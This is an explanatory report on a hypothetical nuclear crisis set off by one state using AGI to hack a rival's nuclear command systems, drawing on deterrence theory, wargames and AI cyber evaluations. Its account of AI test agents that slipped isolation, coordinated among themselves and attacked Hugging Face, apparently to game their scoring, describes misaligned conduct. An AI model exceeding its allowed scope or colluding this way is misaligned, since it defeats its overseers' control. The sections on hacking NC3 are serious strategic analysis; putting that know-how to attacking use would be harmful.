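# Nuclear Escalation in a Crisis over AGI and Hacked Systems

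## The crisis described, and the terms it needs

This report covers a hypothetical crisis between two states. One has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, and has broken into the other's computer systems. The other finds out and considers using its nuclear weapons while it still can. No such crisis has happened. People who write about it rely on deterrence theory, the record of earlier nuclear crises, wargames, published doctrine, and tests of how well current AI systems hack, but the sequence of events itself comes from theory and conjecture.

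In autumn 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI already existed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect it within a decade and a few maintain it has arrived. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), some definitions require human-level performance at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly such a system could surpass that level.

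### How the crisis unfolds

The crisis starts when one state, the hacking state, obtains AGI. A government programme may have built it, or a company whose systems the government can use. The AGI need not be superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Because software is easy to copy, the number of copies may matter more than how intelligent each one is. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country throwing "100 million Alan Turings" at its adversaries' cyber defences. The figure is rhetorical, but it illustrates why a state with AGI might get into networks that had kept human hackers out.

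Operators in the hacking state then use the AGI to gain unauthorised access to systems in a nuclear-armed rival, the hacked state. They can use this access for spying or sabotage, or keep it in reserve. The hacked state will find these hard to tell apart, since access that lets an intruder read a system often lets them change it too. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an undated blog essay, notes that the break-in may come well before anyone exploits it, which leaves a government unsure how secure its defences are.

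The hacked state's leaders then learn of the AGI and the intrusion at the same time. Their analysts might find traces of an intrusion too fast and too varied for any human team, and infer that an AGI was involved. Or an informant might report the AGI, prompting a search that uncovers the intrusion. In either case, the investigators cannot know how many compromised systems they have missed, and the intruder may have tampered with their search tools. The intruder may be able to do no more than read ministers' mail, or it may be able to blind the country's radars or stop a launch order from arriving.

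The leaders now have roughly five options, some of which they can combine. Waiting gives the investigators time, but it is most dangerous if the intruder is already inside the launch system and about to act. Disconnecting the affected networks cuts off any access the intruder had through them, but leaders need many of those networks to follow events and command their forces, and nobody knows whether a government could do it at scale. Smith and colleagues report that when RAND, an American research organisation, put officials and analysts through a simulated cyberattack in 2025, players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems and wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Negotiating requires the hacking state to admit what it did, and then some way to confirm that it has stopped. The Metasophist expects undetectable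 AGI to make any non-aggression pact hard to enforce. Leaders could also retaliate without nuclear weapons, through sanctions, cyberattacks, or conventional strikes on the data centres that run the AGI, though Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The last option is to use nuclear weapons, which could mean anything from a single demonstrative explosion to an attack on the rival's entire arsenal.

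### What NC3 consists of

The severity of the intrusion depends largely on how close it is to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and order a nuclear response. The sensors include infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, early-warning and air-surveillance radars, and detectors that register nuclear explosions. Links on the ground and in space carry their data to command centres in deep bunkers, vehicles or aircraft, where officers assess it and brief whoever has the power to decide. Similar links carry the decision to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Procedures specify who may give the order, how a crew checks that an order is genuine, and what the crew does if nobody answers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000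 Hours podcast that NC3 in the United States comprises more than 150 separate systems.

### Five variants

The crisis changes a good deal with what the intruder entered and who gave the order.

In the civilian variant, the intrusion reaches power, water, transport or hospitals but no military systems. The hacked state keeps its full ability to retaliate, so the argument for using nuclear weapons before losing them is at its weakest. An attack of this kind can still be severe. The RAND exercise opened with an attack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players, most of them in the role of senior officials advising the president, said it was an act of war if China had done it.

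The dual-use variant concerns systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, such as a radar network or a military communications satellite. The hacking state may want only an advantage in a conventional war, but the same access would work equally well for interfering with the other side's nuclear forces, and leaders there have no way to know what the hacking state intends.

In the NC3 variant, the intruder is inside the warning sensors or the channel for launch orders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author on the subject, told 80,000 Hours that cyber operations were the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, though he stressed how uncertain any such judgement is. He also warned that anything resembling an attack on those systems could start an escalatory spiral. The intruder may only be spying, but the hacked state has less reason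 to believe that here than if the intruder were in any other system.

In the company variant, a company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) break in without orders from any government. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly violate rules meant to constrain them. RAND's exercise simulated a much more extreme case. A week into the crisis, players learned that uncontrolled agents spreading through the world's digital systems had carried out the attack. Their preferred response depended almost entirely on who was responsible. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait,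 but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted fast cooperation with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. RAND's agents had no known owner. A company's agents would be harder to deal with in one respect, because the company has a home country whose denials, even if true, would convince few people.

In the false-discovery variant, either the intrusion or the rival's AGI is not real. The apparent intrusion may have been a malfunction, or a third country may have planted the evidence for it. Alternatively, the intrusion may be real, but the rival has good hackers rather than AGI. Mistakes about AGI would be easy to make. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

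On the first day, the hacked state's leaders will not have the facts that distinguish these variants. An unexplained program on a military communications server, for example, would fit every variant except the civilian one.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

What such leaders might do depends first on their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the clearest example. They are very hard to find, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's figure, so a single surviving submarine could devastate the attacker. When both rivals have this capability, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, a condition called mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates its restraining effect to the late 1950s.

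A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Specialists also call this a counterforce attack or a "splendid first strike". To disarm Russia by force, for example, an attacker would have to find its submarines, its silos and the trucks that carry its mobile missiles, and hit them all at nearly the same time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani named two other ways to block a second strike: disabling the rival's NC3 so that no order gets out, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. Hacking mainly affects NC3, so an intrusion can look like the start of a disarming strike even when no missile has been launched.

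Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two states with submarines at sea have it, but it is missing when both keep all their bombers on a few airfields within each other's range, because whoever strikes first destroys the other's force on the ground, and both governments know it. Rendall and colleagues write that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger".

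A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, while a preemptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to attack. Writers often confuse the two. In the early Cold War, the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking the Soviet Union as it developed its nuclear capability. The Metasophist calls this pre-emptive, but by the usual definitions it was preventive. The standard textbook case of preemption is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. In a crisis over AGI and hacked systems, the hacked state's leaders have both motives at once. They have a preventive reason to strike when they learn of the AGI, because the rival will only get stronger, and a preemptive reason when they learn of the intrusion, because the attack may already have begun.

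Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when leaders knowingly raise the stakes, as American leaders did in 1962 when they risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but one whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. For example, an intelligence service might enter a satellite network to read an army's messages, unaware that the network also carries nuclear orders, and the victim might conclude that a disarming strike is under way.

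Accidental nuclear use is use that no authorised leader intended, caused by error, malfunction or unauthorised action. Goldstein and Salib describe one way this could happen. States frightened of AGI might build "dead hand" systems, which launch missiles automatically unless someone sends a coded abort signal at regular intervals. If officials then disconnected a hacked network that happened to carry the signal, the missiles would launch without anyone having decided to fire them.

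False alarms fit this scheme badly. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on cloud tops for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). If he had reported an attack and Soviet leaders had fired in reply, the launch would have been intentional, so strictly it would not have been accidental use, though many writers would call it that. A nuclear response to a false discovery of AGI or of an intrusion would likewise be intentional but based on a mistake.

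Launch under attack means launching nuclear missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack and before it lands. Land-based missiles take roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a government that plans to launch in that time has to rely on sensors that an intruder may have corrupted. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their leaders. Britain has something close to it. A submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to fire. Goldstein and Salib think that fear of AGI could lead the United States to spread launch authority more widely, and that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

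### Where the idea comes from

No single work appears to describe the whole crisis. This account combines separate arguments, most of them recent, and several come from blogs and online forums rather than academic research on deterrence.

The Metasophist may be the oldest source for a substantial part of this crisis. The essay is undated but refers to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in 2020, as recent. It sets a Hegemon against a Challenger, asks how one would react to news that the other was close to AGI, and raises the possibility of an AGI already hidden in a country's radar or military communications. It does not combine these into a scenario in which a nuclear-armed government finds the hidden AGI and has to decide what to do. It concludes that AGI under human control would not greatly increase the probability of conflict, partly because a Challenger facing a runaway Hegemon would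 be the weaker party and so could not feasibly strike first. That is doubtful if the Challenger has a nuclear arsenal, and the essay itself counts nuclear retaliation as a restraint on a Hegemon considering an attack.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about a period of very fast AI-driven progress, explains the motive for striking early more plainly. A state that gets far enough ahead might put itself beyond retaliation, and a state that is behind might foresee this and conclude that it has no better option than to start a war first. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that people will probably recognise the moment at which AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, so rivals have reason to consider military options, including nuclear ones, before it comes.

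Other authors, including Goldstein and Salib and later Pimpale, start from nuclear weapons and ask whether a lead in AI could let one state disarm another. Lalwani and Winter-Levy ask the same question and expect deterrence to survive, but they also warn about what a discovered intrusion into nuclear command systems could set off. RAND's games provide evidence about how officials might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the Two Moonshots scenario, a companion to the exercise on rogue agents, players who believed that being first to AGI would bring rewards wanted a more aggressive response.

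Rendall and colleagues come closest to describing the combined crisis. Within a few pages they discuss cyberattacks that compromise a state without its knowledge, governments that are quick to attack, and preventive war against a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, but they treat these as separate dangers. They are also sceptical about preventive war. They argue that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". The discovery of an intrusion would weaken both arguments, because the intrusion would be concrete evidence of a formidable capability, though not necessarily of superintelligence, and no government would regard it as harmless.

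## What hacking can do to nuclear command systems, and what AI adds

An intrusion into NC3 could blind a state's warning sensors or falsify their readings, delay its launch orders, corrupt the data its leaders rely on, or make them stop trusting systems that still work. There is no public record of hackers doing any of this to a nuclear-armed state. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Stanford political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider said that nobody had yet seen a cyberattack create nuclear effects or lead a state to use nuclear weapons. Claims about such effects therefore rest on technical reasoning, equipment faults with similar results, and attacks on other targets. The evidence on AI hacking ability is firmer, but it comes from simulated company networks.

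### Effects on warning, orders, data and trust

Faking a missile attack on the United States would be hard because American officers check warnings against two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radars and infrared satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". An intruder would have to falsify both sources and make them agree on how many missiles were coming and from where. Blinding the system would also be hard. Schneider (2026) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that modern warning networks use many kinds of sensor. An intruder would need a separate exploit (a way of using a particular software flaw) and a separate way in for each, and the software that combines their readings can discard any that disagree with the rest. She thinks the processing centres where the readings come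 together are more exposed. An intruder there might alter both sources at once, and the two-source rule would then offer much less protection.

A false warning or a loss of warning data would probably be short. Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a false missile warning would be recognised once the missiles should have landed, though the minutes before that could be very dangerous. Blindness lasts until operators repair or bypass whatever failed. Schneider expects that cutting the power or cooling to a processing centre would do little lasting harm, because it should have generators and manual backups, so an attacker would benefit only by striking almost at once. A state blinded by a hack therefore has reason to expect missiles soon.

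Launch orders are also hard to stop for long. Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it fanciful that a cyber "kill switch" could permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command. He thinks an attacker could achieve a "pause button" at most. Given time, commanders could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to pass on an order, and some states may have prepared them. Nuclear-armed states also probably run several command systems side by side, and an attack would delay some forces longer than others. The United States, for example, flies E-6B aircraft that relay orders to submarines and can also control the launch of land-based missiles. Schneider adds that an intruder needs physical access to tamper with a cable, and must be within range and break the encryption to tamper with a radio relay.

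A pause could still matter a great deal if missiles were already on their way. Acton explains that it would give the attacker more time to destroy weapons on the ground, and that missile defences can more easily intercept an uncoordinated retaliation. A pause would matter least for submarines at sea, since waiting does not make them easier to find.

Sabotage of the weapons themselves could last much longer. Schneider describes an attacker tampering with components, such as computer chips, before they go into many different weapons, which would take years of planning. The age of American warheads gives them some protection. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons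 Cybersecurity*, a summary of GAO's report, adds that weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. In a separate 2022 report, GAO found that gaps in oversight left NNSA with little assurance that its subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. Someone planning such sabotage might start with that information.

The best-documented case of corrupted data is Stuxnet, a computer worm researchers discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. As Acton recounts, it also made the monitoring equipment give falsely reassuring readings to keep operators from finding out why the centrifuges were failing. The plant's control systems had no direct internet connection, and the worm probably arrived on removable drives. An air gap, the physical separation of one network from others, therefore makes intrusion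 much harder but not impossible.

In a nuclear crisis, the equivalent would be false data about the readiness of a state's own missiles or the movements of its rival's. The corruption would last until someone noticed it and found every altered record. Such an attack is limited mainly by how much the intruder has to know. Acton explains that sophisticated malware generally has to be tailored to one target, that its makers usually cannot test it properly, and that it stops working once the victim finds it and fixes the flaw.

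Armed forces that use AI to sort their data give an intruder another target. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain that specially crafted inputs can make a neural network misidentify them with high confidence, and that an attacker can corrupt what the network learns by tampering with its training data. They thought cautious nuclear bureaucracies were unlikely to adopt AI early. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton has since said that US Strategic Command, which he headed, will use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop". Human oversight is a weak safeguard if all the information that person sees is false.

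Lost trust is the hardest of these effects to repair. Engineers can test a restored satellite link, but no test can prove that a network has no intruder in it. Schneider argues that as data-processing algorithms grow more complex, operators understand them less, so even small manipulations could lead operators to distrust everything the system shows. A government in that position might try to make its weapons less dependent on electronics. Acton gives two examples, both of which make unauthorised use easier: removing permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent such use, and giving launch authority to the fairly numerous junior officers who can pass on an order without electronic communications.

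Distrust can also hold people back. Schneider cites evidence that people tend to be overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, and uncertainty about hacking mostly slowed down the players in her wargames, one of which had 580 participants. An officer who doubts his screens may doubt a report of incoming missiles, though he would have as much reason to doubt a report that there are none.

### How network structure decides the danger

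Writers on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons disagree about whether hacking makes nuclear war more likely. Schneider argues that they disagree because they overlook how states build their networks. She starts from percolation theory, which describes how networks fall apart as they lose nodes (the points that links connect). A network of many small nodes with many paths between them can still work after losing a large share of its nodes. In the simplest model, where links are random and each node has four on average, one large connected part survives until about three-quarters of the nodes have failed. But a network with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing very few nodes, especially if an intruder targets the hubs.

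She combines this with whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network, which specialists call entanglement. Each combination leads to a different danger.

| | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear only** | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

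Deliberate use is most likely where an attacker can be confident of the result. An intruder in a centralised, purely nuclear network knows what the network is for and can expect the damage to be wide and lasting. Nuclear command posts come closest to this kind of network. There are few of them, and their few links run mostly in one direction, because governments want to be sure nobody else can order a launch. Schneider considers them the most dangerous targets and the hardest to break into.

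If conventional and nuclear forces share network hubs, an attacker trying to win a conventional war can unintentionally damage nuclear command, causing inadvertent escalation. If they share a network of many small nodes, losing any one node matters little, but the network is so complex that nobody can predict how a disruption will spread. Schneider connects this unpredictability with accidental nuclear use.

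She worries most about attacks on data and trust, because she thinks they are dangerous and more likely to succeed than other attacks. Fear of hacking might lead a government to put its forces on alert and delegate launch authority in advance. Even a minor disruption could then lead to accidental nuclear use.

She derives all this from theory, since there are no nuclear cases to test it on. Her account of deliberate use is mainly about an attacker who expects to get away with a first strike, which here would be the hacking state. It also matters for the hacked state, whose leaders may fear that the intruder now expects to get away with one. The ranking doesn't settle which path to war is most likely. In the interview, Schneider said that the article takes no position on that, but that the empirical evidence points to deliberate escalation.

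### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Acton has written most about the shared systems in the top row of that table. In his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, he argued that the vulnerability of command systems raises the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. One shared system is America's AEHF communications satellites, which the Congressional Research Service lists as serving both nuclear and conventional forces. If China hacked them during a war over Taiwan just to slow American ships and aircraft, American commanders could not be sure it was leaving the nuclear links alone.

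A state that fears for its arsenal may take a hack as the start of a disarming strike. Acton thinks China, Russia, Pakistan and probably North Korea already have this fear. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it could make a different mistake, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". American missile defences rely on early-warning data, so Washington might read interference with the warning system as Russian preparation for a nuclear attack.

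The states concerned see the danger differently. Acton quotes two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found Chinese analysts acutely aware that hackers might get into their country's nuclear command system. Russian experts have disagreed in public. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, argued that isolation and heavy protection probably make Russia's command system invulnerable to cyberattack, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

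A hacking state could also reach a nuclear network by mistake. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and the security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010. Acton warns that malware meant for a conventional network could also get into a nuclear one. The two networks are difficult to separate completely, partly because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, which link the two networks. An AGI might map a network well enough to avoid such mistakes, but the hacked state would not know how careful the AGI had been.

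Schneider mentions Joseph Nye and Jon Lindsay, who argue that links between civilian and military systems can give attackers a reason for restraint. That works only if the attacker knows what a network carries and cares what else it might break. Separating the systems also has a drawback, because Schneider argues that an intruder then knows exactly which network it has entered. A state that separates its nuclear network may therefore reduce the danger of inadvertent escalation but increase the danger of a deliberate first strike, unless it also builds in enough redundancy.

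### Spying, or preparing to attack

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham observe that most cyberattacks need groundwork inside the target network, and that the network's operator often cannot tell this groundwork from spying. A state might use force first because it has detected preparations for an attack, or because it has mistaken ordinary spying for them. Buchanan and Cunningham note that analysts worry most about a state finding a rival's hackers inside its NC3 during a crisis.

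Acton gives two reasons why investigators cannot settle the question just by examining the malware. Working out what a program can do takes time, and leaders may have to decide sooner. Even a quick and certain finding that the malware could only copy files would not help much, because the intruder could install something destructive through the same flaw until engineers found and repaired the flaw. Intruders also plant malware in peacetime and leave it inactive for a future war, so a program's inactivity does not show that it is harmless.

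Proven spying alone would be alarming. Acton writes that spying on a rival's command systems might reveal the locations of its mobile missiles, which an attacker would need for a disarming strike. He also compares hacking with satellite photography. A state that camouflages its missile trucks never learns whether the camouflage worked unless somebody attacks them, but a state that catches an intruder in its command network knows that some of its defences failed, and may conclude that an attack is near. An intruder can steal only information that the state records. For example, only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so no headquarters computer holds its position.

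Investigators then have to work out what they have missed. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of 250 American NC3 systems, well above the 150 or so that Lalwani mentioned. If an intruder planted ten hidden programs and a search had a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the probability of missing at least one would be about 65 per cent. The investigators do not know whether the intruder planted ten programs or one. In the extreme case that Acton describes, a state learns of the attack only when it tries to launch and cannot.

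### Faults, and what official reviews can establish

In October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders or known whether someone else was trying to launch them. He also wrote that officials considered it possible that hackers had broken into the system. The Air Force quickly traced the failure to an improperly installed circuit card, but this was in peacetime, with no crisis over AGI.

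When a system fails in such a crisis, its crew would probably suspect a hacker first. Acton expects a state worried about hacking to interpret ambiguous signs in the worst way, and notes that operators may be tempted to blame a hacker for a failure that would otherwise be their own fault. A crew could also mistake sabotage for a malfunction, because a competent attacker can make it look like one.

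American law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service lists further measures, including an independent review of the risk that hacking could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. Congress ordered that review in its defence act for 2022. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced another audit, to assess how effectively the department reduces cybersecurity risks to its high-risk NC3 systems (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). These reviews show that the American government takes the danger seriously, but outsiders can't use them to judge how exposed the systems are, because the detailed findings are largely classified. Much less is public about Russia's or China's systems.

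### What AI systems can measurably do

The best public measurements of AI hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. One set of tests consists of short tasks, such as finding and using a flaw in a single program. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes.

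In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year rather than nearly threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded that trend. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are little evidence for a trend, and AISI did not know whether the jump was the start of faster growth.

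AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over in many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* covers the first success, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers the hardest range so far, for which AISI published results in December.

| Simulated network | Defences | Results |
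|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small company network, 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for human experts | Weak, with no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: a network with industrial control systems of the kind used in power plants | No active defenders | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy: a company doing sensitive commercial research | Hardened, with automated protection but no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

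AISI had not planted any route into Zero Energy, so the models had to look for weaknesses themselves. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. AISI spent five months building the range and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

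OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement on 1 September 2026, when "Path to Astra" named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The April 2025 version of the framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI was judging its own product, so AISI's later tests are a valuable outside check.

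No public test has targeted a real NC3 system, and Zero Energy differs from one in important ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the experiments the models ran to solve Zero Energy might have exposed them on a network with human defenders. The models also began on a machine already connected to the target network, and getting that connection may be the hardest part of attacking an isolated military network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable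 security team.

AI most weakens protections that rely on attackers being short of skilled labour. Schneider argues that having a variety of sensors, aircraft and missiles protects a state because attackers must spend time and money on a separate exploit for each. If costs like those on Zero Energy carried over to military systems, which nobody has shown, variety would protect much less. Physical barriers would remain more effective, since even a very capable program can cross an air gap only through a person, a tampered component or a radio signal. Defenders can use AI too, and AISI says that some have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

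News of AGI could do harm even if the intrusion never reached NC3. Acton argues that a state that does not expect to detect a cyberattack could rationally conclude, without any sign of one, that it might be under cyberattack. Merely believing that the opponent has very sophisticated hackers could therefore cause a false alarm. He wrote this in 2020 about human hackers, and a government that has just learned of a rival's AGI would have much more reason to believe this of its opponent.

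### Intrusions that no state ordered

The hacked state may also wrongly blame its rival's government, as in the company variant. METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated during a test of their hacking ability, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, which falls short of breaking into them. No public evidence suggests that any of these agents came close to accessing a nuclear system.

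The delay in identifying the source is the most worrying part for a nuclear crisis. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a government had called the company before then, it could have honestly but wrongly denied involvement.

States have blamed the wrong party before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Acton quotes Richard Clarke, then a White House official, as saying that U.S. officials "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

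AI agents can leave detailed records, which METR used to reconstruct what happened at Hugging Face. If a company lost control of its agents, its government could offer such records to the hacked state as proof that it had not ordered the hack. But that government's country would have an AGI that could probably have forged the records, so the hacked state would have to decide whether to believe them.

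## Why a hacked state might strike first

A hacked state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival should expect nuclear retaliation, so a simple comparison of the likely damage nearly always favours waiting. Its leaders might still strike if they believed their own weapons were about to stop working or the rival was going to attack anyway. The arguments about this choice draw on deterrence theory, simple arithmetic, and what analysts know about how hard it is to disarm a nuclear state.

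### An advantage nobody can prove

Nuclear weapons deter best when the other side knows about them. A government loses little by parading its missiles and testing them in the open, because a rival who knows all about them still can't do much to stop them. By contrast, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain that hackers rely on flaws the victim has not noticed, so revealing an exploit usually means losing it. The hacking state can use its access or keep it in reserve, but it will struggle to use it as a credible threat. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls this the "cyber commitment problem". Hackers have to reveal their access to prove that they are not bluffing, and the target can then patch or rearrange its networks.

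The two governments can hold very different beliefs about who would win. If the hacking state has secretly gained the ability to delay its rival's launch orders, it has less reason to fear retaliation and can act more boldly. The rival, unaware of this, keeps making threats with an arsenal that may no longer work.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why such disagreements are dangerous. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain.

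A secret hack is an extreme case of private information. As an invented example, suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. If both think the first state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and will accept any settlement worth more than that. The second state expects 20 − 10 = 10, so it will concede up to 90. Any settlement that gives the first state between 70 and 90 suits them both. Now suppose the first state's advantage comes from a hack the second doesn't know about. The second thinks the odds are even, expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, and will concede no more than 60. The first still wants at least 70, so no settlement satisfies both, and the first state can't justify its demand without revealing the hack.

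Both sides would lose far more than 10 in a nuclear war, so almost any settlement would be better than fighting, and the dispute is over who will back down. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon compares this kind of crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A secret hack makes chicken more dangerous because the hacking state thinks it has disabled its rival's weapons and no longer fears the crash, while the rival expects the hacking state to swerve.

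All this assumes that the victim doesn't know about the hack. Finding out could raise or lower the danger. Gartzke and Lindsay note that most earlier writers worried about attacks the victim can see, because these might push it to use its weapons before it loses them. They worry more about attacks that stay hidden, and think the victim might also learn from a visible attack that the balance of power is worse than it had thought, and so decide to compromise.

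That is mildly reassuring about a crisis that starts with the discovery of an intrusion. But leaders who can't tell how far the intrusion went will trust their weapons less without knowing any better who would win. To frighten them into a compromise, the hacking state would have to show them how much it could disable, and would then lose the ability to disable it. To calm them, it would have to reveal the whole intrusion, and they couldn't tell whether it had left anything out. Lindsay dismisses arms control for hacking for a similar reason. It relies on participants promising not to lie, and a state that planned to lie would make the same promise.

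Discovery of a hack also puts pressure on the state that carried it out. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme known mainly from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. Its reported methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think American planners probably did not intend to do this without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet Union would have expected an attack and soon repaired its systems, and the planners could not have repeated the operation because the repairs would have made much of their intelligence useless.

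Once its rival found the intrusion, a hacking state that had been preparing an attack would have to attack before the rival's engineers finished securing the hacked systems, or give up the plan. The hacked state's leaders can work this out, so they have a reason to fear an early attack even if the intruder was only spying.

### Why a promise would not settle it

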